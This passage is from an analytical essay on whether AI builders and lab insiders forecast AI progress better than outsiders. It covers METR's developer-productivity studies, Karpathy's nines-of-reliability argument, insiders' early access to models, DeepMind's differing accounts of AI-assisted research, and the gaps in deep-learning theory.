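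The engineers had already tested their changes to the model's design and data, so they looked for other differences between the two runs. One was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips. SmolLM2 had fitted on a single chip, while SmolLM3 needed two. The engineers trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the loss was higher with it. They traced the problem to the seed, the number that starts a random number generator. Both chips were using the same seed, so parts of the model that should have started with different random values started with identical ones. The team corrected the seed and restarted the run from the beginning, discarding a trillion tokens of training.

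Like the laser's long lead, the bug was easy to describe once someone had found it. It is harder to write down how the engineers came to suspect a problem when the loss graph looked normal. Even that suspicion relied on a fairly explicit record, the saved results of an older model, and the run had gone a long way before they acted on it.

Engineers also have to check their intuitions about data. The playbook warns that training a small model on a lot of scientific papers may not make it better at science and can even make the model worse, because the papers are specialized and narrow in style. So engineers train small models on different mixtures of text and compare them. They then have to judge whether the best mixture will also suit a large model, which they can't afford to test many times.

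Builders also learn to distrust published improvements. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many proposed changes to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a single codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were either minor or developed in that same codebase, which suggests that a gain often depends on details of the original setup. Other gains shrink as models grow. Companies that have paid for large training runs know which ideas failed in them and have little reason to tell competitors.

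People who work with AI's output every day can also see problems that benchmarks miss. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the automated tests in a well-known benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

### Each further nine

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving software for five years, has made the best argument for using this sort of knowledge in forecasts. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that once a demonstration works 90% of the time, getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting from 99% to 99.9%. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a self-driving car in about 2014, and engineers were still working on self-driving more than a decade later.

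Each nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so Karpathy's claim amounts to:

*work needed = work for one nine × log₁₀(1 ÷ failure rate)*

A product that may fail only once in 100,000 attempts needs five nines (99.999% reliability). If each nine takes the same amount of work, a demonstration that works nine times out of ten still has four-fifths of the work left, even though it looks 90% finished. Long tasks require even higher reliability at each step. If an agent must get 20 steps right in a row and can't recover from mistakes, 90% reliability at each step gives it a 12% chance of finishing. The chance rises to 82% with 99% reliability and to 98% with 99.9%.

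A gap remains between demonstrations and dependable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Demonstrations can also miss bottlenecks elsewhere in the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. Code review became the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more code needed revision. The programmers probably noticed this well before economists could measure it.

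Karpathy's argument is about how much work remains, but a forecast also depends on how fast that work gets done. Human engineers set the pace at Tesla, and AI may now be changing it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes an investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. If the pace of work doubles, each nine will take half as long, but we can't judge from Karpathy's years at Tesla whether that will happen.

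How reliable a system must be also depends on its use. A self-driving car must almost never fail, but a criminal who can attack 100 targets at little cost can use an agent that usually fails. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99% chance of getting into at least one target. Unreliability that delays a product for years may therefore offer little protection against misuse.

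Now that Karpathy has published the argument, anyone can assess most of it. But they still have to trust his judgment, based largely on experience with one product, that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work.

### Do developers know how much AI helps them?

METR has tested whether builders can judge the tools they use. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from their projects, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed for each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code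 editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers also described the study to experts in machine learning and economics and paid them more for more accurate forecasts.

| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
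| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought afterward that it had taken 80. They thought this even though they had accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

The machine learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier labs, gave almost the same answer as the economists, and both groups were further off than the developers. Researchers rarely ask builders and outsiders the same question about AI and then find out the answer, as they did here. Knowing machine learning didn't help in this case, but it was only one question, and the answer surprised nearly everyone.

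The developers were good judges of other aspects of their work. Their predictions of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell which tasks were hard. They also had unwritten knowledge about their projects. They reported that the AI failed to use it, and Becker and colleagues list this failure among the likely causes of the slowdown.

These developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. A developer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI, so this kind of mistake can persist through many hours of practice.

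The slowdown is uncertain, because 16 people is a small sample. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* allows for quite different results in repeated trials, and puts the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79%. The evidence that these developers misjudged the effect is stronger. Even if AI made them just 2% slower, their estimate of 20% faster was 22 points too optimistic.

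### What the follow-up changed

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but AI now seemed more likely to save time than to slow developers down.

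METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

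The missing tasks were probably ones on which AI would have saved a lot of time, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favor large speedups, compared with 6% for the experiment overall.

The slowdown is therefore no longer a good description of AI's effect on programmers, but the follow-up doesn't show that programmers have become better at judging that effect. As of May 2026, METR knew of no study other than the 2025 trial that had compared people's beliefs about AI with their own measured results.

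Programmers' own estimates have meanwhile become much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the measure. This may be partly because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that their project hardly needs. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

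In November METR piloted a study design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which every participant had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because everyone used AI, the pilot couldn't measure how much AI helps compared with working alone, but it suggests that a programmer's impression of these tools can be out of date within a year.

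### Which judgments practice trains

Builders' judgment improves with practice when they soon find out whether they were right. How much of this feedback they get varies a lot, even within their daily work.

| Judgment | What the builder finds out |
|---|---|
| Why did this training run fail? | Whether the repair works, often within days |
| Will this mixture of data help? | How small test models perform, within days or weeks |
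| How long will this task take? | How long it took |
| How much time does AI save me? | How long the task took one way, never both |
| When will this product be dependable? | The answer for one product, after years |
| Will transformative AI end badly? | Nothing so far |

Builders therefore deserve to be taken very seriously when they say a model isn't dependable enough for a job they know well. If they add that it will take another ten years, they are also estimating how fast the field will move, and daily work teaches them much less about that. The developers in METR's trial misjudged how a tool affected their own work on projects they had known for years, so familiarity alone doesn't make estimates accurate.

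In METR's survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI in the value of their work than any other group. METR tentatively attributes this to their knowledge of its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If that is right, reading a published result improved their judgment more than using the tools did, and people who have never built AI systems can read it too.

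## Do people inside frontier labs see evidence that others lack?

Some builders know things because of where they work, regardless of their skill. A new sales hire at a frontier lab, for example, may get to use a model that no professor has tried. This access is easy to confuse with skill because many researchers at frontier labs have both.

People inside a lab can see at least four things before outsiders do:

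- unreleased models
- scaling experiments, in which researchers train a series of small models and use the trend in their errors to predict how a much larger one will do
- failed training runs
- research plans, including which projects will get the most computing power

Some people with access to this evidence don't build AI systems. Government evaluators have tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI also let some outsiders test GPT-4 before its release. One of them, Nathan Labenz, could compare the unreleased model with the public statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Labenz later told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that Altman's statements were generally "a pretty good guide to what the future will hold".

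People who work at one frontier lab are outsiders at the others. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, 2026, giving Google's new model a score of 53 on its Intelligence Index. Only selected users had access to Argon then, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which customers could already use, had the same score. By that measure, a Google engineer who had spent weeks with Argon had not seen a more capable model than those already available to the public.

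### How long is the lead?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had about seven months with a model that most people didn't know existed. The lag in 2026 is harder to state as one number. According to *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, OpenAI finished GPT-6's pre-training, the long first stage of training, on March 24. GPT-6 was still unreleased on August 5, more than four months later. But OpenAI had reportedly put the gains from that model into a smaller release, GPT-5.5, and restarted GPT-6 on a bigger base, so the public already had some of what insiders had seen in March.

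A lab can also have a model that does something no public model has done. The 3SUM hypothesis was a standard assumption about how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that it is false. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. They had the skill to work at this level, but they and their colleagues elsewhere couldn't find out for themselves what else the model could do, because Anthropic hadn't released it.

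A forecast about Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is the best example of how outsiders go wrong without access. The FutureSearch forecaster who made it had worked at Google from 2014 to 2022 and made forecasts there, especially about AI, so they had relevant skill but out-of-date access. In June 2026 they predicted that the model would come out around July 1, with an 80% confidence range ending on August 6. It hadn't come out by August 5. Google had apparently scrapped the underlying model and rebuilt it after it did badly at coding.

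The author then became more pessimistic about Gemini 4's release date. Google had reportedly begun pre-training it in late July. Large pre-training runs take a hundred days or more, further training takes months, and a 30-day federal review now precedes each frontier launch. FutureSearch's median release date was June 15, 2027, and its 80% range began in March. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, eight months before the median.

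The same forecaster was too optimistic in June and too pessimistic in August, and inside information would have corrected both errors. People at Google knew that the first model had failed, when the second had actually started training, and how that training was going. Other outsiders did better, since many industry watchers expected Gemini 4 in late 2026, but they had no way to show that their guess was right.

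The research firm SemiAnalysis was harsher, writing in August that Gemini was finished and that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading lab, according to Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, a Financial Times interview that ran in Arabic translation. Morris spoke to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of DeepMind that month. Kavukcuoglu said the lab had worked out six or seven months earlier what to invest in, and that those investments had succeeded one by one. If so, DeepMind's leaders already had reasons for confidence when SemiAnalysis made its assessment. But Kavukcuoglu said this after the investments had succeeded, and lab heads give fewer interviews about investments that fail.

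Access doesn't make insiders reliable even about their own products. When OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-6 in March, Altman, who had as much access as anyone, said the launch was "a few weeks" away, but he was wrong by months.

### The case against trusting insiders

In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that industry leaders "are not significantly better informed than the rest of us". Several news outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. People in the industry had predicted for years that training larger models on more data would keep producing large gains. Now many of them said this approach was reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and probably the best-known believer in scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone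 was now "looking for the next thing".

Narayanan and colleagues took this reversal as evidence that insiders' forecasts aren't worth much, since very little new information had come out to justify it. They considered two reasons to listen to insiders anyway, the first being that companies know how their unreleased models perform. They accepted this, but thought it gave companies a lead of a few months at most, because several are close to the frontier and some publish their models. That is a small advantage in a three-year forecast. They added that insiders who had gone public with warnings mostly turned out to be relying on the same speculation as everyone else.

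The second reason is skill, but they argued that universities have as much technical expertise as industry. They also doubted that forecasting takes deep knowledge of machine learning, because most AI forecasts extend a trend line and the outcome also depends on business and social factors that engineers tend to neglect. Willison (2024), a software developer, recommended the essay in his blog post *19th December 2024*. He quoted its conclusion that the reasons to trust insiders more "aren't very important", while their commercial incentives are an obvious reason to trust them less.

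The day after Willison's post, OpenAI announced o3, a model that solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. In mid-November, about five weeks before the announcement, Altman had posted "there is no wall" while newspapers were reporting a slowdown. Many people read this as salesmanship, and it may have been that too, but Altman presumably knew about the work that led to o3, so this is a fair example of an insider being right early.

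o3 undermines the essay less than it seems to. Narayanan and colleagues had written that letting models compute for longer before they answer, the method behind o3, could bring rapid gains in the short term, though they expected the gains to be uneven across subjects. They could work this out because OpenAI had released o1, an earlier model of the same kind, in September. They had also said it was too early to declare model scaling dead, and Google later used more computing power to train Gemini 4 than it had for any earlier model. Three outsiders using public evidence got the direction of progress about right, but they didn't know how large the next jump would be or that it was days away.

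Insiders have continued to disagree. A year after the essay, Sutskever told Dwarkesh, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. Google was soon preparing a larger training run than any before it. Both sides had access to frontier research, so anyone who trusts insiders still has to choose which ones to believe.

The essay's argument about expertise is well supported. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are academics, and in METR's 2025 trial the machine learning experts, some from frontier labs, forecast no better than economists. The essay's argument about access is right for three-year forecasts but wrong for short ones. In November 2024, OpenAI's staff were a better source than outsiders on what AI would be able to do by Christmas.

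### How fast the advantage fades

How much insiders' early access to models helps them forecast depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If the time horizon doubles every four months and insiders use models four months before the public does, insiders are one doubling ahead.

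| How far ahead the forecast looks | Doublings in that time | Share that insiders have already seen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1 year | 3 | 33% |
| 3 years | 9 | 11% |
| 10 years | 30 | 3% |

An insider making a six-month forecast needs to predict only the last two months. In a ten-year forecast, the insider has to guess at 29 of the 30 doublings, and an outsider at all 30. The right-hand column is the lead divided by the length of the forecast, so it doesn't depend on the speed of progress.

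Many people instead ask when AI will reach some level, and the answer depends heavily on the rate of progress. In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or about every 89 days since 2024. Thirty doublings would take 10.8 years at the first rate and 7.3 years at the second. That difference of about three and a half years is ten times the insiders' lead, and it comes entirely from the choice of which public data to include.

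Outsiders can also recover part of the lead by extending the trend. In *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal log of METR's results, akimakimov used the 89-day doubling time to project a time horizon of about 10.7 hours for February 2026. METR then measured 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The projection was too low by 0.44 of a doubling, or under six weeks of progress at that rate. METR's margin of error on the 14.5 hours was wide, so this one result can't establish much about the method, but the projection was not very far from what Anthropic's staff already knew.

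Thirty doublings would multiply the time horizon by about a billion. A model that could do a working year of 2,000 hours would be only about seven doublings beyond Opus 4.6. If that is enough for transformative AI, a lead of one doubling covers a seventh of the distance instead of a thirtieth, and insiders deserve much more attention. The argument for trusting insiders is therefore partly circular, because their access matters most if transformative AI is near, which is the question people want them to answer.

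Some inside evidence remains useful for longer forecasts. Insiders with a four-month lead know how good the next model is, but they can also learn from scaling experiments whether a method will go on improving. If a method has stopped working, that is evidence about the rate of progress, which affects every later year of the forecast. The reports of trouble in late 2024 seemed to be evidence of this kind. They also show how easily people misread it, because progress continued by another route. An insider who forecasts several years ahead from a failed run has to judge whether the field will find a way around the failure, and the run itself provides little evidence about that.

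### One lab, two accounts

If AI starts to speed up AI research, all these forecasts change, and people inside the labs should be the first to notice. Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether this is happening there.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, and DeepMind attributed the difference to more computing power and organizational investment.

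In the interview published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu credited Google DeepMind's recent jump in capability and its faster releases to AI systems that help improve AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called this recursive self-improvement a major factor.

AI's contribution may have grown between the two statements. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) dates the four Gemini 4 launches from October 13 to November 18, so three of the models came after Argon, the model DeepMind had assessed. But six weeks is a short time for AI to go from providing no significant acceleration to being a major factor. Kavukcuoglu also traced the lab's recovery to bets made in the spring, well before the October assessment.

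The two statements are more likely about different things. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to produce a new model, and that AI makes it three times as fast. Coding then takes 10% of the original time and the other work still takes 70%, so the whole project takes 80% as long as before. A manager could reasonably call AI a major factor in how the team works, but someone measuring the whole process would find it only 1.25 times as fast, which could be hard to distinguish from the effect of buying more chips.

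A steady trend is also compatible with a lot of help from AI. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without new help, and AI could be providing enough to keep the trend steady. To find out, DeepMind would need to know how fast it would have progressed without AI. The programmers in METR's trial were misled because they lacked the same comparison.

The two statements also had different audiences. DeepMind made the first in a safety assessment, where a finding of rapid acceleration would have raised awkward questions about releasing the model. Kavukcuoglu made the second to a newspaper while promoting new products. These circumstances don't make either statement false, but each speaker might have said the same thing even if the evidence had been slightly different.

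The same disagreement exists outside Google. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. Some observers take the growing use of AI inside the labs as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. They mostly agree about what the labs are doing but disagree about what it will lead to, so more access would help only if the labs collected evidence that distinguishes the two possibilities.

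An outsider can still use a specific claim from an insider. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes a post by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research, about the idea that Anthropic's Mythos model had made the company's employees four times as productive. Greenblatt said this would radically shorten his timelines if it were true. He was willing to change his mind a lot based on something only Anthropic could observe, but he wanted to know whether Anthropic had really observed it. That seems like the right attitude, given how badly programmers estimate their own speedups.

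### Are the people closest to the work less certain?

A study of nuclear missiles may help in deciding which insiders to believe. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie compared how confident different groups were that American missiles would hit their targets. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them. For instance, the military planned to fire the missiles over the Arctic but tested them over the Pacific. Officers and officials who relied on the figures and were committed to the missile program were more confident than the engineers. People who opposed the program or preferred bombers had the most doubts.

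Uncertainty is fairly high among the people doing the work, lower among committed users one step away, and higher again among outsiders and opponents. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the certainty trough. Collins and Evans made the same point when they observed that scientists near a dispute are surer than those involved in it. MacKenzie based the curve on interviews and documents and didn't measure anyone's certainty, so it is better to treat it as a suggestion about where to look than as a law.

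More than 1,350 employees of frontier companies signed a 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of AI development. The text, which Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark reproduces, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". The signatories acknowledge this uncertainty even though they have as much access as anyone. DeepMind's safety assessment was also more cautious than the company's chief, who manages the research from a step further away.

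Tesla is a mixed case. Electrek (2025) contrasts Elon Musk's repeated promises of self-driving cars with the more doubtful views of engineers who used to lead the work, including Andrej Karpathy. Musk fits the trough quite well as a committed user of other people's engineering. But Electrek also criticizes Tesla's current head of self-driving, who is closer to the work than Musk or Karpathy, for endorsing Musk's predictions. Karpathy and the others became free to express doubts when they left, so the contrast may have more to do with employment than with distance from the work. Bettors on the website Polymarket made money in 2025 by predicting that Musk would miss that year's deadline, though most of them had presumably never seen Tesla's internal data.

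The surveys don't settle it either. Industry researchers and academics gave the same median chance of extinction, but AI Impacts didn't ask how sure respondents were of their answers, and two people who both say 5% can differ widely in confidence. It is also hard to say who counts as a producer of knowledge about AI catastrophe. An engineer who trains models produces knowledge about training, but may rely on a colleague's safety tests to judge whether AI will escape human control. MacKenzie would expect people who are one step removed from producing the knowledge, as this engineer would be, to be too sure of themselves.

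When an insider sounds certain, it helps to know which results they produced themselves and which they heard about at work. An engineer who says "I ran this test last week and the model failed it" has evidence that an outsider lacks. But if the same engineer is certain that the next decade will go well, or badly, working at the lab adds very little support to that claim.

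## Can people build systems without understanding why they work?

A programmer who writes a tax calculator decides what it does with every kind of income. Engineers don't decide a neural network's behavior in that way, because they train the network instead of writing it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four things that people choose:

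- the architecture, which is the sequence of mathematical operations the network applies to its input
- the data
- the objective, which measures how well the network does on the data
- the learning rule, which adjusts the parameters to improve that measure

The usual learning rule, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody chooses their final values. Builders can read any of these values, but the values interact in such complicated ways that reading them explains very little.

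Making a system, predicting its behavior, and understanding why it behaves that way take different kinds of knowledge. A baker can make good bread, and predict what a hotter oven will do to it, without knowing what yeast is. That experience helps less at high altitude, where dough rises differently. Forecasts of transformative AI are about systems that nobody has built yet, so it matters how much of builders' knowledge comes from experience without understanding, like the baker's.

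### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi told an audience of AI builders at NIPS (now NeurIPS) that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He was accepting an award for an influential older paper he wrote with Benjamin Recht. Alchemists made useful discoveries by trial and error but had little idea why their recipes worked. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) draws the same comparison with cryptography before it had a mathematical theory. That precedent is rather worrying, because designers of old ciphers often believed them unbreakable until somebody broke them.

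Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, thought the charge was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and airplanes before aerodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had already led the field to neglect neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked, but nobody could prove that training would reach a good solution, so researchers turned to methods that came with proofs.

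The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Recht, 2017) explained that the speakers hadn't meant "alchemy" as an insult and cared more about better experiments than about more mathematics. The speakers also admitted that one of their examples of mysterious behavior was an ordinary bug, in which a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that the problem was teaching. He wrote that LeCun had probably become so good at building networks by running more experiments than almost anyone, and that newcomers had no simple principles to learn from instead.

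LeCun's history is good evidence for trusting builders about what works. People who judged neural networks by their results were right, and those who waited for a proof missed the most important method in the field. But LeCun agreed with his opponents that builders often didn't know why the networks worked.

### Networks that could have memorized

A model generalizes if it does well on examples it didn't see in training. In 2016 the standard theory gave little reason to expect this of a large neural network, because a model flexible enough to fit anything can simply memorize its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks really were that flexible. They took CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, and gave every picture a random label, so that a frog might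 count as a truck. Then they trained the same networks with the same settings as before. These are the results for one network with about 1.6 million parameters:

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network learned all the random labels, although they had nothing to do with the pictures, and took only a little longer than it did to learn the real ones. It then did no better than guessing on new pictures. So the network could have memorized the real labels too, but when trained on them it learned something that also worked on new pictures.

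Two standard theoretical measures, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, depend on how many different labelings a type of model could fit. Both rows of the table describe the same type of model, so these measures give the same guarantee for both, and that guarantee has to be loose enough to allow for the failure in the second row. Engineers' techniques for discouraging memorization didn't explain the result either, since two of them together raised accuracy on new pictures only from about 86% to 89%.

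Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theory several decades old can explain the puzzle. It looks at how simple the trained network is, not at everything the network could have learned. Leaving out some small terms, one such result is:

*error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √(0.69 × compressed size in bits ÷ (2 × number of training examples))*

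The compressed size is the number of bits needed to store the trained network, using a compression method fixed in advance. Recording a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, so a network that has memorized 50,000 random labels needs roughly 166,000 bits. The square root is then more than 1, which makes the guarantee worthless, because the error can never exceed 100% anyway. If a network trained on the real labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits (an invented figure), its error would be guaranteed to be at most about 26%. Wilson also reproduces the effect with much simpler statistical models, so it isn't unique to neural networks.

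This explains why a network that compresses well should generalize, but not why gradient descent finds such networks when so many others fit the data equally well. Simon and colleagues still count this as unsolved, and *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026) calls generalization a central puzzle. It also reports that networks that have perfectly memorized the same random labels behave quite differently on new inputs. Random labels are an extreme case, since they leave the network no real pattern to find. Even so, the finding shows that getting every known example right doesn't necessarily determine what a network will do on new inputs.

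### A method with the wrong explanation

In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing from one layer of a network to the next so that their average and spread stay steady. Networks trained faster with it, and within three years most builders used it by default. Ioffe and Szegedy proposed that it helped by steadying each layer's input, which otherwise keeps changing as the earlier layers learn.

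In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalization works by stabilizing the layers' inputs. After each normalization they added random noise, whose average and spread changed at every step, making the inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization. If stability were the explanation, the benefit should have disappeared, but the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one with none. A network without batch normalization couldn't train at all with the same noise.

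Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change. A direction that lowers the loss then keeps lowering it over a greater distance, so training can safely take bigger steps. Their measurements support this, though several other ways of rescaling had the same effect. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggested a different benefit, that the technique lets training adjust the length and direction of a set of parameters separately.

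Thousands of builders had used batch normalization without noticing that the accepted explanation of why it worked was wrong, because their networks trained well regardless. Daily use shows builders whether a technique works without testing their explanation of why, so their explanations deserve less trust than their advice about what to try.

Theory has caught up with practice in some areas. Engineers used to search for a good learning rate, the size of each adjustment in training, separately for models of different sizes. Simon and colleagues describe theoretical work that lets engineers find the rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that theorists understand about 95% of "double descent", in which a model's error on new data rises as the model grows and then falls again, but leaves open when fitting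 noise does harm. Nobody knows for certain why some learning rules work so much better than others on language models. Simon and colleagues expect a full theory, yet more than eight years after Rahimi's speech they judge that training large models "remains more alchemy than science".

### What steam engineers couldn't calculate

LeCun compared Rahimi's complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Watt's much better one went into service in 1776. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the analysis that led to thermodynamics. For more than a century, engineers improved steam engines without a correct theory of heat. They could compare two engines by how much coal each burned to do the same work, and keep whatever changes helped.

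They couldn't learn from this how good an engine could ever be. Carnot showed that there is a limit, which depends only on temperature. In modern form, with temperatures in kelvins, it is:

*highest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)*

An engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C can turn at most 19% of its heat into work (1 − 303 ÷ 373), however well people build it. To do better, the engineer needs hotter steam or a colder condenser. Someone who had watched engines improve for fifty years could have drawn a trend line, but couldn't have known where it would flatten or what would raise the limit. LeCun's comparison is therefore a good defense of building first and explaining later, but it gives little reason to ask the builders how far the technology will go.

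Gilbert, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, rejects the comparison, arguing that this sort of engineering historically rested on natural science, so that people who understand how water behaves can build a dam of any size. That is wrong about steam engines, which came a century before the science that explained them. But the dam example does show that theory lets engineers be confident about a size nobody has tried, and AI companies keep building models at new sizes.

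### Predicting the loss and predicting abilities

Builders do have a tool for predicting larger models, the scaling law, which is a formula that links a model's loss to its size and the amount of data. The best-known form comes from a 2022 DeepMind study whose main model was called Chinchilla:

*L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β*

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With those values it gives these predictions:

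| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 14% |

Each row needs about 100 times as much computing power as the one above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18. The last column is a geometric average calculated from the loss.

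E looks like a limit similar to Carnot's, but researchers estimate it by fitting a curve rather than deriving it from a theory. DeepMind's researchers estimated it at 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 from data they reconstructed from one of DeepMind's charts, and traced much of the disagreement to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents α and β in advance from the data and the architecture, so nobody can predict from first principles when the pattern should break.

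The formula still predicts loss well. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested it on two large sets of training runs. Its average error was about 0.8% within the range of sizes used to fit it, and between 2.5% and 5.2% for models well beyond that range. Their own version, which lets size and data interact, cut the larger of those errors to 0.7% but hardly improved the smaller one. At a loss of 1.96, a 5% error is about 0.10, which is more than half the reduction in loss from the last hundredfold increase in computing power in the table.

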